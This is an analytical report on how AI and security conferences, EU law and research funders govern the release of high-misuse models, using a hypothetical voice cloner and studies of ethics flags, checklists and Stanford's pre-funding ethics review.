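Every NeurIPS submission includes a checklist of 16 questions. In question 11, authors state whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and data collected from the internet. They explain their answer in a sentence or two. Under NeurIPS's 2026 template, authors should release such models "with necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use of the model". They can require users to follow guidelines, restrict access or add safety filters.

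NeurIPS rejects papers that leave out its checklist, but answering "no" to the question about safeguards is generally not a reason for rejection. In the checklist template, NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and asks authors for a "best faith effort".

The conference's code of ethics contains almost the same instruction, and breaking the code can lead to rejection. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, who chaired the committee behind the code, wrote that researchers could often reduce harm through practical steps, including "more purposeful dissemination" of models and datasets. But the code's example of a safeguard is to make users agree to a code of conduct, which a fraudster can accept and then ignore.

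The code is also less strict about deception than about weapons. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. If a method could help people commit fraud or impersonate a public figure, authors should say so, but they can still publish it. Another clause prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, this could exclude almost any voice cloner, but NeurIPS evidently reads it more narrowly, since it accepted the VASA-1 paper in 2024 although Microsoft feared that people would use the model for impersonation.

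### Rules that favour sharing

Question 4 of the checklist is whether the paper gives all the information needed to reproduce its main results. The template warns authors who ran experiments that answering "no" "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". The safeguards question has no such warning. Judging by the template, a team that says too little about how to rebuild its voice cloner takes a bigger risk with reviewers than a team that puts the cloner online without conditions.

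NeurIPS does not require public weights. Authors who present a new model can either provide access to it or explain how to reproduce it, for instance with instructions for building the training dataset. They can limit access to registered users if other researchers still have some way to check the results. Reviewers can't reject a paper just because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution. In 2026, the separate track for evaluations and datasets required authors to submit their data and code with the full paper.

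Under the code of ethics, authors should make the code, weights and settings of their systems accessible so that outsiders can examine them. This instruction comes directly after the one to control the use of risky models, and the code of ethics doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict.

### A voice cloner under both sets of rules

Suppose a university team has built a model that copies a voice from a few seconds of speech. The table shows how the team could probably answer the two questions under five release plans.

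| What the team does | Can others reproduce the results? | Are there safeguards? | What a fraudster gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the code and weights without conditions | Yes | No | A working voice cloner |
| Posts them with a list of forbidden uses | Yes | Yes | A working voice cloner |
| Gives the weights only to researchers who register | Yes | Yes | The method, and the model if somebody passes it on |
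| Withholds the weights but explains how to build the dataset and train the model | Yes | Yes | Instructions for a reimplementation |
| Withholds the weights and leaves out important steps | No | Yes | The idea, and evidence that it works |

The rules therefore let the team restrict its model and still publish at NeurIPS. Requiring users to register would satisfy both checklist questions, but somebody would have to check the applicants, perhaps for years after the doctoral student who built the model has left. The team could instead write a list of forbidden uses in an afternoon and give the same two answers, because the checklist does not distinguish safeguards that obstruct fraudsters from rules that fraudsters can ignore.

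The team can let reviewers test its code without publishing it. NeurIPS accepts code and data in a file of up to 100 megabytes and forbids reviewers to share them. After acceptance, it asks authors for links that the wider scientific community can use, so confidential review only postpones the decision about public release.

The recordings used for training raise a separate problem of consent. Under the code of ethics, authors who create a dataset from real people's data should ask for explicit consent or explain why they couldn't. A team that collected thousands of voices from the internet would probably explain. The safeguards question wouldn't add much, because its specific advice on internet data is to avoid releasing unsafe images.

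### Conferences on language technology

A team with a propaganda generator might submit to a language technology conference instead. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* includes a question about whether authors discussed the risks of their work, and a suggestion that they consider citing earlier work on measures such as gated release. It has no question about whether they have put safeguards on a risky model.

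Another question, about intended use, comes closer to a release condition. Under the guidance, authors should try to limit a model or dataset to circumstances in which people can use it safely. They also should not use data obtained for research to build anything more than a research prototype, especially a commercial product. This would rule out selling a text generator trained on such data. A public download labelled "for research only" might still comply, although the authors couldn't control what people did with it.

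Here too, authors can answer "no" if they give a reason. They risk rejection without review if they repeatedly fail to explain their answers or point to the relevant parts of the paper. At ACL Rolling Review, misleading answers can have the same result. The conferences have a clearer penalty for a badly completed form than for a model released without safeguards.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed that publication requirements become stricter as reviewers perceive more risk. A paper on voice cloning would then have to meet conditions that a paper on translation would not. NeurIPS's question about models with "a high risk for misuse" is a step in this direction, but submitting authors decide whether it applies, and "not applicable" is an acceptable answer.

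### Stricter rules in computer security

NeurIPS told reviewers in 2023 that they could expect a paper presenting a new attack to include defences, "as is standard in computer security". Security researchers often publish work that could help criminals, and their conferences have more detailed rules about it.

For its 2026 security conference, USENIX required an ethics appendix in every paper. By default, authors had to consider everybody the research might affect, describe the harms they reduced and those they did not, and explain why they decided to do the research and to publish it. The organisers could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. Reviewers assessed the ethics of all submissions, whereas NeurIPS sends only flagged papers for ethics review. In its guidelines, USENIX also says that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish.

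*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the 2026 rules of six security conferences. The table shows the findings for four of them: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). "Conditional" means the conference requires something only in certain cases or merely encourages it.

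| 2026 rules | USENIX Security | S&P | CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| Analysis of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Required |
| Measures to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Discussion of misuse | Conditional | Not listed | Conditional | Not listed |
| Organisers may reject papers that do not comply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

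NDSS tells authors to anticipate and address the possible negative consequences of both conducting and publishing their research. ACM CCS refers authors to USENIX's ethics policy for details and warns that approval from an institutional review board isn't always enough to show that they acted ethically.

Happe and Cito point out that USENIX's requirement on reducing harm lets authors list the remaining risks instead of offering measures to reduce them. A team could comply by admitting that fraudsters might use its voice cloner and that it had done nothing to stop them, although reviewers could still reject the paper for that reason.

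For the 2027 conference, whose first submissions were due in August 2026, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. It expects most papers that use established methods to need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to concentrate on new or substantial risks. It still requires an open science appendix.

These conferences also receive few papers from people who build generators. USENIX may reject a paper without a full review if it has no clear application to security or privacy. A paper testing whether cloned voices can get past a bank's identity check would meet this requirement, but one that only presents a better voice cloner probably wouldn't, and its authors would submit it to a machine-learning or speech conference.

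### When security researchers may withhold code

USENIX (2024) introduced its open-science policy for the 2025 conference. Authors had to make their results available or explain why they couldn't. According to its *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX would reject a paper if the code and data were not shared publicly and permanently, even if reviewers had conditionally accepted it. For 2026, USENIX required authors to share these materials at submission so that reviewers could use them.

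The 2026 rules allowed exceptions for licences, for possible harm to people who took part in a study, and for methods that attackers could use before defences were in place. The last exception suits software flaws better than voice cloners, whose developers may never be able to say that defences are ready. The 2027 rules use the broader term "adversarial risk", which fits voice cloners better.

Authors also have to persuade reviewers that their reason for withholding material is sufficient. If they fail, they must share the material or give up publishing the paper at the conference, according to its *Submission instructions*. This policy could pressure a team to release something it considers dangerous. NeurIPS puts less pressure on authors to share, but it also doesn't require anyone to judge their reasons for withholding.

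USENIX expects authors to share whatever they can, even when they have a valid exception. In its example, a team that can't publish a company's dataset should still publish its own source code. This makes sense for most security papers, but good training code for a voice cloner could give a programmer working for a fraudster much of what the team was trying to withhold.

Permanent storage causes a further difficulty. The instructions tell authors to use archives such as Zenodo instead of GitHub or a personal website, where copies might disappear. This helps anyone who wants to check the results ten years later, but it also means the authors can't simply remove the model if people start using it for fraud.

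Under the 2027 rules, authors should, if possible, give reviewers even the material they do not intend to publish, and state in the paper which parts will stay private. This is a useful compromise because reviewers could test the voice cloner while the public got only the paper. Testing it would help reviewers judge whether the results were genuine, but people who wanted to build a detector later would need to arrange access separately.

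Authors can also ask USENIX to delay publication of an accepted paper until the first day of the conference. For the first group of 2027 papers, final versions are due on 14 January and the conference starts on 11 August, so the delay could last almost seven months, about as long as the longest delay Shevlane attributes to the staged release of GPT-2. IEEE S&P promises in *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* to publish papers as soon as authors send in the final version. USENIX allows preprints, and a delay by the conference achieves little if the authors have already posted one.

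### Recognising a danger without reducing it

Happe and Cito also examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about AI agents that test security by breaking into computer systems. In 31 papers (57%), the authors recognised that others could misuse the work. In eight (15%), they reported a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricting access to the agent or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. If general security advice also counts, the share rises to about a third.

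Authors took far more care over their own experiments. 91% of the papers described precautions such as running the agent in an isolated laboratory or having a person approve its actions. These precautions protect other people from accidents during the research, but someone who downloads the agent can remove them.

Researchers had publicly released their code in 21 papers. They said they were withholding it or restricting access for security reasons in only four, and didn't mention its availability in 23. Happe and Cito also calculated that, at most, 38 papers (70%) would include some measure against misuse. This figure assumes that all 23 teams that didn't mention availability had withheld their code as a precaution, and it counts general security advice as a measure. Most of the difference between 15% and 70% comes from the assumption about those 23 teams, who didn't explain their motives.

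Among papers that released code or potentially harmful prompts, 70% acknowledged the danger of misuse, compared with 44% of the others. Perhaps researchers who planned a release felt more need to discuss it.

Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit is a baseline for measuring the rules' effect. It also concerns computer intrusion, not manipulation, and some teams may have taken precautions that they didn't mention. Still, the pattern resembles what Liu and colleagues found at NeurIPS in 2021, where many authors described harms and very few had done anything to reduce them.

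Happe and Cito suspect that the gap will persist under the new rules, because authors can satisfy most of them by writing about who might be harmed. They want conferences to ask which concrete steps prevent misuse and how much harm the authors would accept. For a voice cloner, authors might answer by naming the person who approves access requests and explaining how the team would revoke access.

### Who checks the answers

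NeurIPS asks reviewers to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. In 2024 it also tested an AI system that compared papers with the checklist. According to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024), only the authors saw the results. The system could therefore remind authors about safeguards they had forgotten, but it couldn't alert reviewers to an author's carelessness. Reviewers also can't tell from a paper alone whether its download page actually asks visitors to register.

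USENIX checks more directly, by having an artifact evaluation committee verify that authors with accepted papers have publicly released what they promised to share. The rules don't describe a similar check that material stays restricted when authors promised to restrict it, though this would often be easy. A committee member could follow the link and try to download the model without permission.

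Outsiders could run the same test at NeurIPS, which publishes the completed checklist with each accepted paper. For every paper that presents a face or voice generator, they could compare the answer to question 11 with what the project's website makes available to the public. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar et al., 2022) makes three recommendations for coordinating ethics review between conferences, the first of which is more research.

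### Whether European law protects a research release

ICML's ethics rules require authors to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) argues that researchers could lose this exemption by publishing their models or systems. The exemption does not mention publication, and putting a system online may count as placing it on the European market, even if the download is free and the researchers work outside Europe.

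A researcher could argue that sharing code is part of modern science and that conferences encourage it. Wernick and Meding answer that a court might define research as the investigation itself, which a team can complete without uploading anything.

Wernick and Meding's argument mainly concerns general-purpose models and systems that the EU AI Act prohibits or considers high-risk. The Act prohibits certain subliminal techniques and systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups, which could affect some research on persuasion. Violations of these prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million. The exemption for open-source software doesn't cover high-risk systems and gives only partial relief to general-purpose models. An ordinary voice cloner may not fall into any of these categories. Wernick and Meding don't discuss the Act's separate transparency rules, which are more relevant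 to synthetic speech.

Under the Act, a model is made available on the market only if it is supplied as part of a "commercial activity", and this condition may be the best defence for a university that posts a model for other scientists. Wernick and Meding think the term has to be broad, because the Act also covers public authorities and many of the systems it classes as high-risk belong to public services. Their reading is plausible for a project with a company partner, but seems less natural for a doctoral student who earns nothing from the release. They concede that regulators are unlikely to make research organisations a priority, and worry more that university lawyers will tell researchers not to publish.

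Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers might avoid the Act's duties for high-risk AI by publishing only a model's weights, because those duties apply to systems, and a model with a user interface counts as a system. But researchers who did this would give up the control over misuse that hosted access provides.

Licences create another conflict. NeurIPS recommends licences that describe a model's intended use and limitations. But a general-purpose model licensed only for research would not qualify as open source under the Act, so its developers could lose the partial relief. The European Commission's guidelines do allow narrower restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

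In late 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the Act and recognised the need for guidelines on the research exemptions, mainly with medical AI in mind. Wernick and Meding want the Commission to state when academic publication triggers the Act's obligations and whether a licence can limit a researcher's liability. They accept that some systems may be too dangerous to publish without controls, but want the EU to write rules for that purpose instead of applying rules it designed for manufacturers.

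## What authors change after an ethics flag

A conference can put pressure on authors only while they still want it to accept their paper. Most papers that ICLR reviewers flag are rejected or withdrawn, and their authors can then take the same work elsewhere. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, published in September 2026 by Kento Nishi and three colleagues at Harvard and MIT, follows these papers to see whether their authors had dealt with the ethical concern by the time the work next appeared in public. It is the most direct test so far of whether a flag changes research.

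### From one version to the next

Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, along with their public reviews, and found ethics flags on 2,498. All the flagged submissions were from 2022 or later because the 2021 records did not include flags. Of the flagged submissions, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of authors before resubmitting it. The researchers therefore searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for several versions of each title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. They narrowed 6,618 candidates to 601 likely matches, read each pair of papers and kept 446.

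For each pair, they found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. If a reviewer had worried about privacy, removing people's names from the dataset counted as a change to the research, while only adding a paragraph about privacy counted as a change of wording.

| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
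| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, access or release | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or tests | 5 | 1.1% |

The last three rows add up to 76 papers, or 17%. Some of these authors added safety tests or got approval from an institutional review board. Others changed what they released or who could get the data, but the researchers did not count release decisions separately. For a voice cloner, that count would be the most useful, since a team can add a safety test to its paper and still put the same model online.

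### Concessions that disappeared

The researchers also read the complete review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover different outcomes. The research seemed to have changed in 11 papers but not in eight, and in the other six the authors had already been following the relevant practice.

Authors often replied at length to ethical criticism before the decision and conceded part of it, but some of these concessions were missing from the next version. Nishi and colleagues attribute this to incentives. During the discussion, a satisfied reviewer can raise the paper's score. After a rejection, the authors face new reviewers who probably don't know about the concession and may not notice the problem.

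This is plausible, but the researchers do not say how many concessions disappeared. Some authors may never have accepted the criticism, since in several replies they treated it as a disagreement about the conventions of their field. They may also have thought the ethical concern had little to do with the rejection. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, while the reviewers who hadn't flagged it gave it a 4 or 5. To get that paper accepted elsewhere, it would make sense to address the other reviewers' complaints first.

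The researchers invited 25 authors to an interview, and three agreed. One described the resubmission as "mostly similar", with another table and more metrics, and complained that reviewers repeated objections to text the authors had already revised. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a coin flip.

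The second author's team did much more between submissions. They cut the part of the paper that reviewers disliked, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people to label data again. But they didn't see the reviews as a reason to change direction. The author accepted several criticisms as fair but thought the main one was about presentation, and called peer review "really about an editorial process". Three interviews are too few to show how common any of these attitudes is.

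### How many papers the flags changed

The 17% is a share of the 446 papers that Nishi and colleagues found again, which are only 24% of the 1,857 they looked for. Authors may have abandoned some of the other 1,411 because of the flag, or changed them so much that the search missed them. The researchers acknowledge that they could be underestimating the effect of flags if authors abandoned flagged papers.

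If authors changed none of the 1,411 missing papers because of a flag, then flags led to changes in at most 76 of the 1,857 papers (4%). If authors abandoned or changed all 1,411 because of a flag, the total is at most 1,487 (80%).

Other studies of rejected papers help narrow this range, because authors give up on many papers that nobody has flagged. Huang looked for 24,900 rejected ICLR submissions and found that 28.8% reappeared on arXiv or in another indexed venue. At that rate, about 535 of the flagged papers would have reappeared, 89 more than the researchers found. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, or 54%. At that rate, 999 flagged papers would have reappeared.

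The table shows what follows if flags explain the whole shortfall, together with all 76 observed changes.

| Assumption about the missing papers | Papers changed or stopped by a flag | Share of 1,857 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags affected none of them | 76 | 4% |
| Flags explain the shortfall from Huang's rate | 165 | 9% |
| Flags explain the shortfall from the NeurIPS 2014 rate | 629 | 34% |
| Flags affected all of them | 1,487 | 80% |

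The 9% is more believable than the 34%. Huang studied the same conference in mostly the same years, while the rejected NeurIPS papers had several years to reappear before anyone looked for them. 1,100 of the 2,498 flags came from ICLR 2026, so many authors had had only months to publish a new version. Even the 9% is rough, because the researchers searched in different ways and Huang's figure covers a different mix of rejected and withdrawn papers.

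All four rows also rest on the assumption that the 76 authors changed their research because of the flag. Authors improve papers between conferences for many reasons, and the study has no comparison group of unflagged papers, so some or all of the 76 might have made the changes anyway. If 12% of similar unflagged papers gained a safety test or a restriction on access before their next appearance, flags would account for only five of the 17 percentage points.

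At NeurIPS, two committees reading the same submissions mostly flagged different ones, so ICLR probably has many similar voice-cloning papers, some that reviewers flagged and others that they missed. Researchers could make a fair comparison by reading the later versions of both groups without knowing which papers had been flagged.

Counting the other 83% as failures would also be unfair. At NeurIPS in 2022, about a quarter of the flagged papers had no apparent ethical issue. If the same share of the 446 ICLR flags were mistaken, about 110 papers had nothing to fix, and the 76 changes would be 23% of the rest. In other cases, the reviewer may have asked only for a better discussion of the risks, which an author could provide by changing only the wording.

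The flags range from biased data to missing consent, so the study offers little evidence about manipulation in particular. Of the 25 papers the researchers read closely, only four involved harmful applications. The share of authors who change their research may well be lower for generative models, because it is easier to delete names from a dataset than to make a voice cloner useless to fraudsters.

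The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were not rejected or withdrawn. A conference has the most power over these papers because it can require changes before publication. All eight papers that NeurIPS accepted on ethical conditions in 2021 met them. The low figures for ICLR therefore cover only papers the conference could no longer influence, and flags could have a larger effect on accepted papers.

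### Whether authors avoid strict conferences

Rejected papers moved between conferences long before any of the conferences had ethics reviewers, so a flagged paper that appears elsewhere unchanged may not have moved because of the flag. Of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014, 427 later appeared in other venues. AAAI, another large AI conference, accepted 72 of them, more than any other venue. Its deadline was six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions, which left little time to change the research.

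*How Visualization PhD Students Cope with Paper Rejections* (2020) describes similar habits in a related field. None of the students interviewed mentioned abandoning a paper after several rejections, but five had sent one to a lower-rated venue. One student was confident that "this will get in somewhere, eventually".

No published study appears to have tested whether authors avoid ethics rules by submitting to other conferences. The closest evidence comes from *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, in which 411 authors explained why they sometimes avoid conferences that publish rejected papers. Of these, 235 feared that later reviewers would hold the rejection against them. Others disliked leaving harsh or mistaken criticism on the public record. So review rules affect where authors submit, but these authors were protecting their chances of acceptance and their reputations, and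 the survey did not ask about ethics rules.

NeurIPS required impact statements in 2020. To see whether authors avoided the requirement, researchers could check whether groups that built face or voice generators sent fewer papers to NeurIPS that year and more to conferences that didn't require statements. Most authors spent less than two hours on the statement, though, so probably few changed their plans to avoid writing one. A rule that forced authors to restrict a model would be a better test.

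### Making a flag follow the paper

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, so that they don't start afresh at each conference. Authors would confidentially name the type of concern and state whether they had changed the research or disputed the flag. The new conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to assess the concern. The ordinary reviewers and area chairs would not see the old reviews or scores, or learn where the paper had been rejected.

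The secrecy matters because reviewers can score a paper lower when they know it is a resubmission. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which 133 master's students, junior doctoral students and recent graduates reviewed 19 papers. Those who were told that their paper was a resubmission scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). All the participants were novices, so experienced reviewers may be less affected, but novices make up a large part of the reviewer pool.

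Conferences have tried similar rules for ordinary rejections. In 2020 NeurIPS made authors declare what they had changed since an earlier rejection, and IJCAI, another AI conference, went further and made them attach the old reviews. ICFP, a programming languages conference, let authors upload old reviews, then dropped the option because nobody had used it. A voluntary system for ethics flags would probably go unused too.

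A compulsory system would need a way to catch authors who don't disclose an earlier flag. Conferences could look up ICLR's flags, which are public, but NeurIPS and ICML keep most of their rejected papers private and would have to share records. All the large conferences would also need to take part, because otherwise authors with an awkward flag would have a good reason to submit to those that didn't, and so avoid the scrutiny the rule is meant to ensure.

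Flags can also be mistaken, and a single careless reviewer could burden a paper for years. Passing on only the flags that an ethics chair had confirmed would be fairer, and it would save work for ethics reviewers, who are already scarce.

With these safeguards, disclosure would probably make authors more careful about dropping their concessions, because someone would ask about them later. It would help less with a voice-cloning model whose weights have been online since the first submission.

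### What researchers consider before they start

Nishi and colleagues would also like conferences to review ethics before authors can submit a full paper. Partnership on AI has similarly recommended that leaders of research groups consider possible consequences sooner.

Researchers seldom think about harm that early unless they have to. Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities for *That's important, but* (2023), nine of them working mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 thought it was important to consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so as a regular part of their research. They mostly did it when a grant application, a review board or a conference required it. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

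Several researchers thought their work was too far from the public to do harm. One, who worked on language models, doubted that anyone wanting to produce fake news at scale would use his group's model. Others relied on their university's review board, although under US rules these boards should not consider the long-term effects of applying research. Many blamed the pressure to publish quickly. One full professor said junior colleagues did not "have enough oxygen to think about these issues".

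Some researchers had changed course, usually after a chance conversation or an unpleasant surprise. One doctoral student's adviser rejected an idea because it could have harmful uses. Another researcher switched topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of her project. Neither decision involved an ethics flag, and comparing drafts of papers would not have revealed the adviser's decision, because there was no paper. Conferences could record such decisions by publishing reports on projects that researchers altered or cancelled because of possible harm, as Do and colleagues suggest.

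Few academics would tell an interviewer that they don't care about harm, so the interviewees may have exaggerated their concern, as Do and colleagues acknowledge. They also had reason to hide their lack of any regular practice, which makes that finding more convincing.

### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to make researchers think about harm at the start of a project. Researchers can't receive their grant until the review is complete. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when it worked with the university's institute for human-centred AI.

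Applicants write at least a page about the risks to society, the principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce them, and how their design applies those principles. The institute first uses scientific merit to choose the proposals it wants to fund. At least two academics read each one, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying projects and can ask the researchers to respond, several times if necessary. It can recommend against funding as a last resort, but the institute makes the final decision.

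The panel considered 41 proposals that year, asked 16 teams to respond, and eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the 35 smaller grants, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. Dual use came up in ten of the researchers' statements and in the panel's comments on eight proposals.

Lead researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. Because so few responded, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 37% to 77%, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page.

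Interviews with 16 researchers support a more cautious conclusion. Four could name a concrete change, and two of these changes were significant. One engineering team studying wellbeing in buildings considered making privacy its main research question. Six others expected the review to influence projects that had barely begun. Five saw no effect, and one said that the panel's comments could have made a difference if the team hadn't already collected its data. That last case is a good argument for reviewing projects early, and suggests that even review at the grant application stage can come too late.

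Stanford's 58% and ICLR's 17% are not directly comparable, because the Stanford researchers described their own behaviour, while Nishi's group compared documents. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of what applicants thought or planned before the review. They were also evaluating a process they had designed, though outsiders conducted the interviews. A few participants had applied for the grant partly because it included an ethics review, so the programme may have attracted people who were already interested in ethics. Their choice is a small piece of evidence that an ethics rule can attract some researchers as well as deter others.

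Early review can also lead to a change of wording. In one project, researchers developing a noninvasive way to measure people's stress at work recognised that oppressive employers or governments could use it for surveillance. The panel asked which design features would prevent this, and the researchers replied mainly about how they would protect their data. They eventually promised to explain the system's privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although an employer could ignore those explanations.

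In a later project on predicting whether new chemicals are toxic, the researchers realised that someone could use their tool to find poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers consulted government officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for help. In response, the panel developed a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine.

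By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), which funds them. Possible misuse came up in 61% of the projects. Stanford HAI believes the process also shapes researchers' later work, but it gives no figures for this or for how many teams kept their promises. The original plan included a yearly check of each project in its grant report, so Stanford may be able to find out.

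Evidence from other funders is no better. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* compared ethics reviews in two European Union grant schemes and found clear differences in procedure, but no evidence about which worked better. Many funders also ask applicants only how their work will benefit society. Prunkl and colleagues point out that this gives applicants little reason to mention harm. Stanford HAI has urged the US National Science Foundation to ask about both benefits and harms.

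Unlike a conference, a funder can act before a voice cloner exists. It could require the team to restrict access to the model as a condition of the grant, then check a year later whether the team had complied. But this works only on people who need the money. A company can pay for its own research, and the volunteers who maintain open face-swapping programs never apply for grants.
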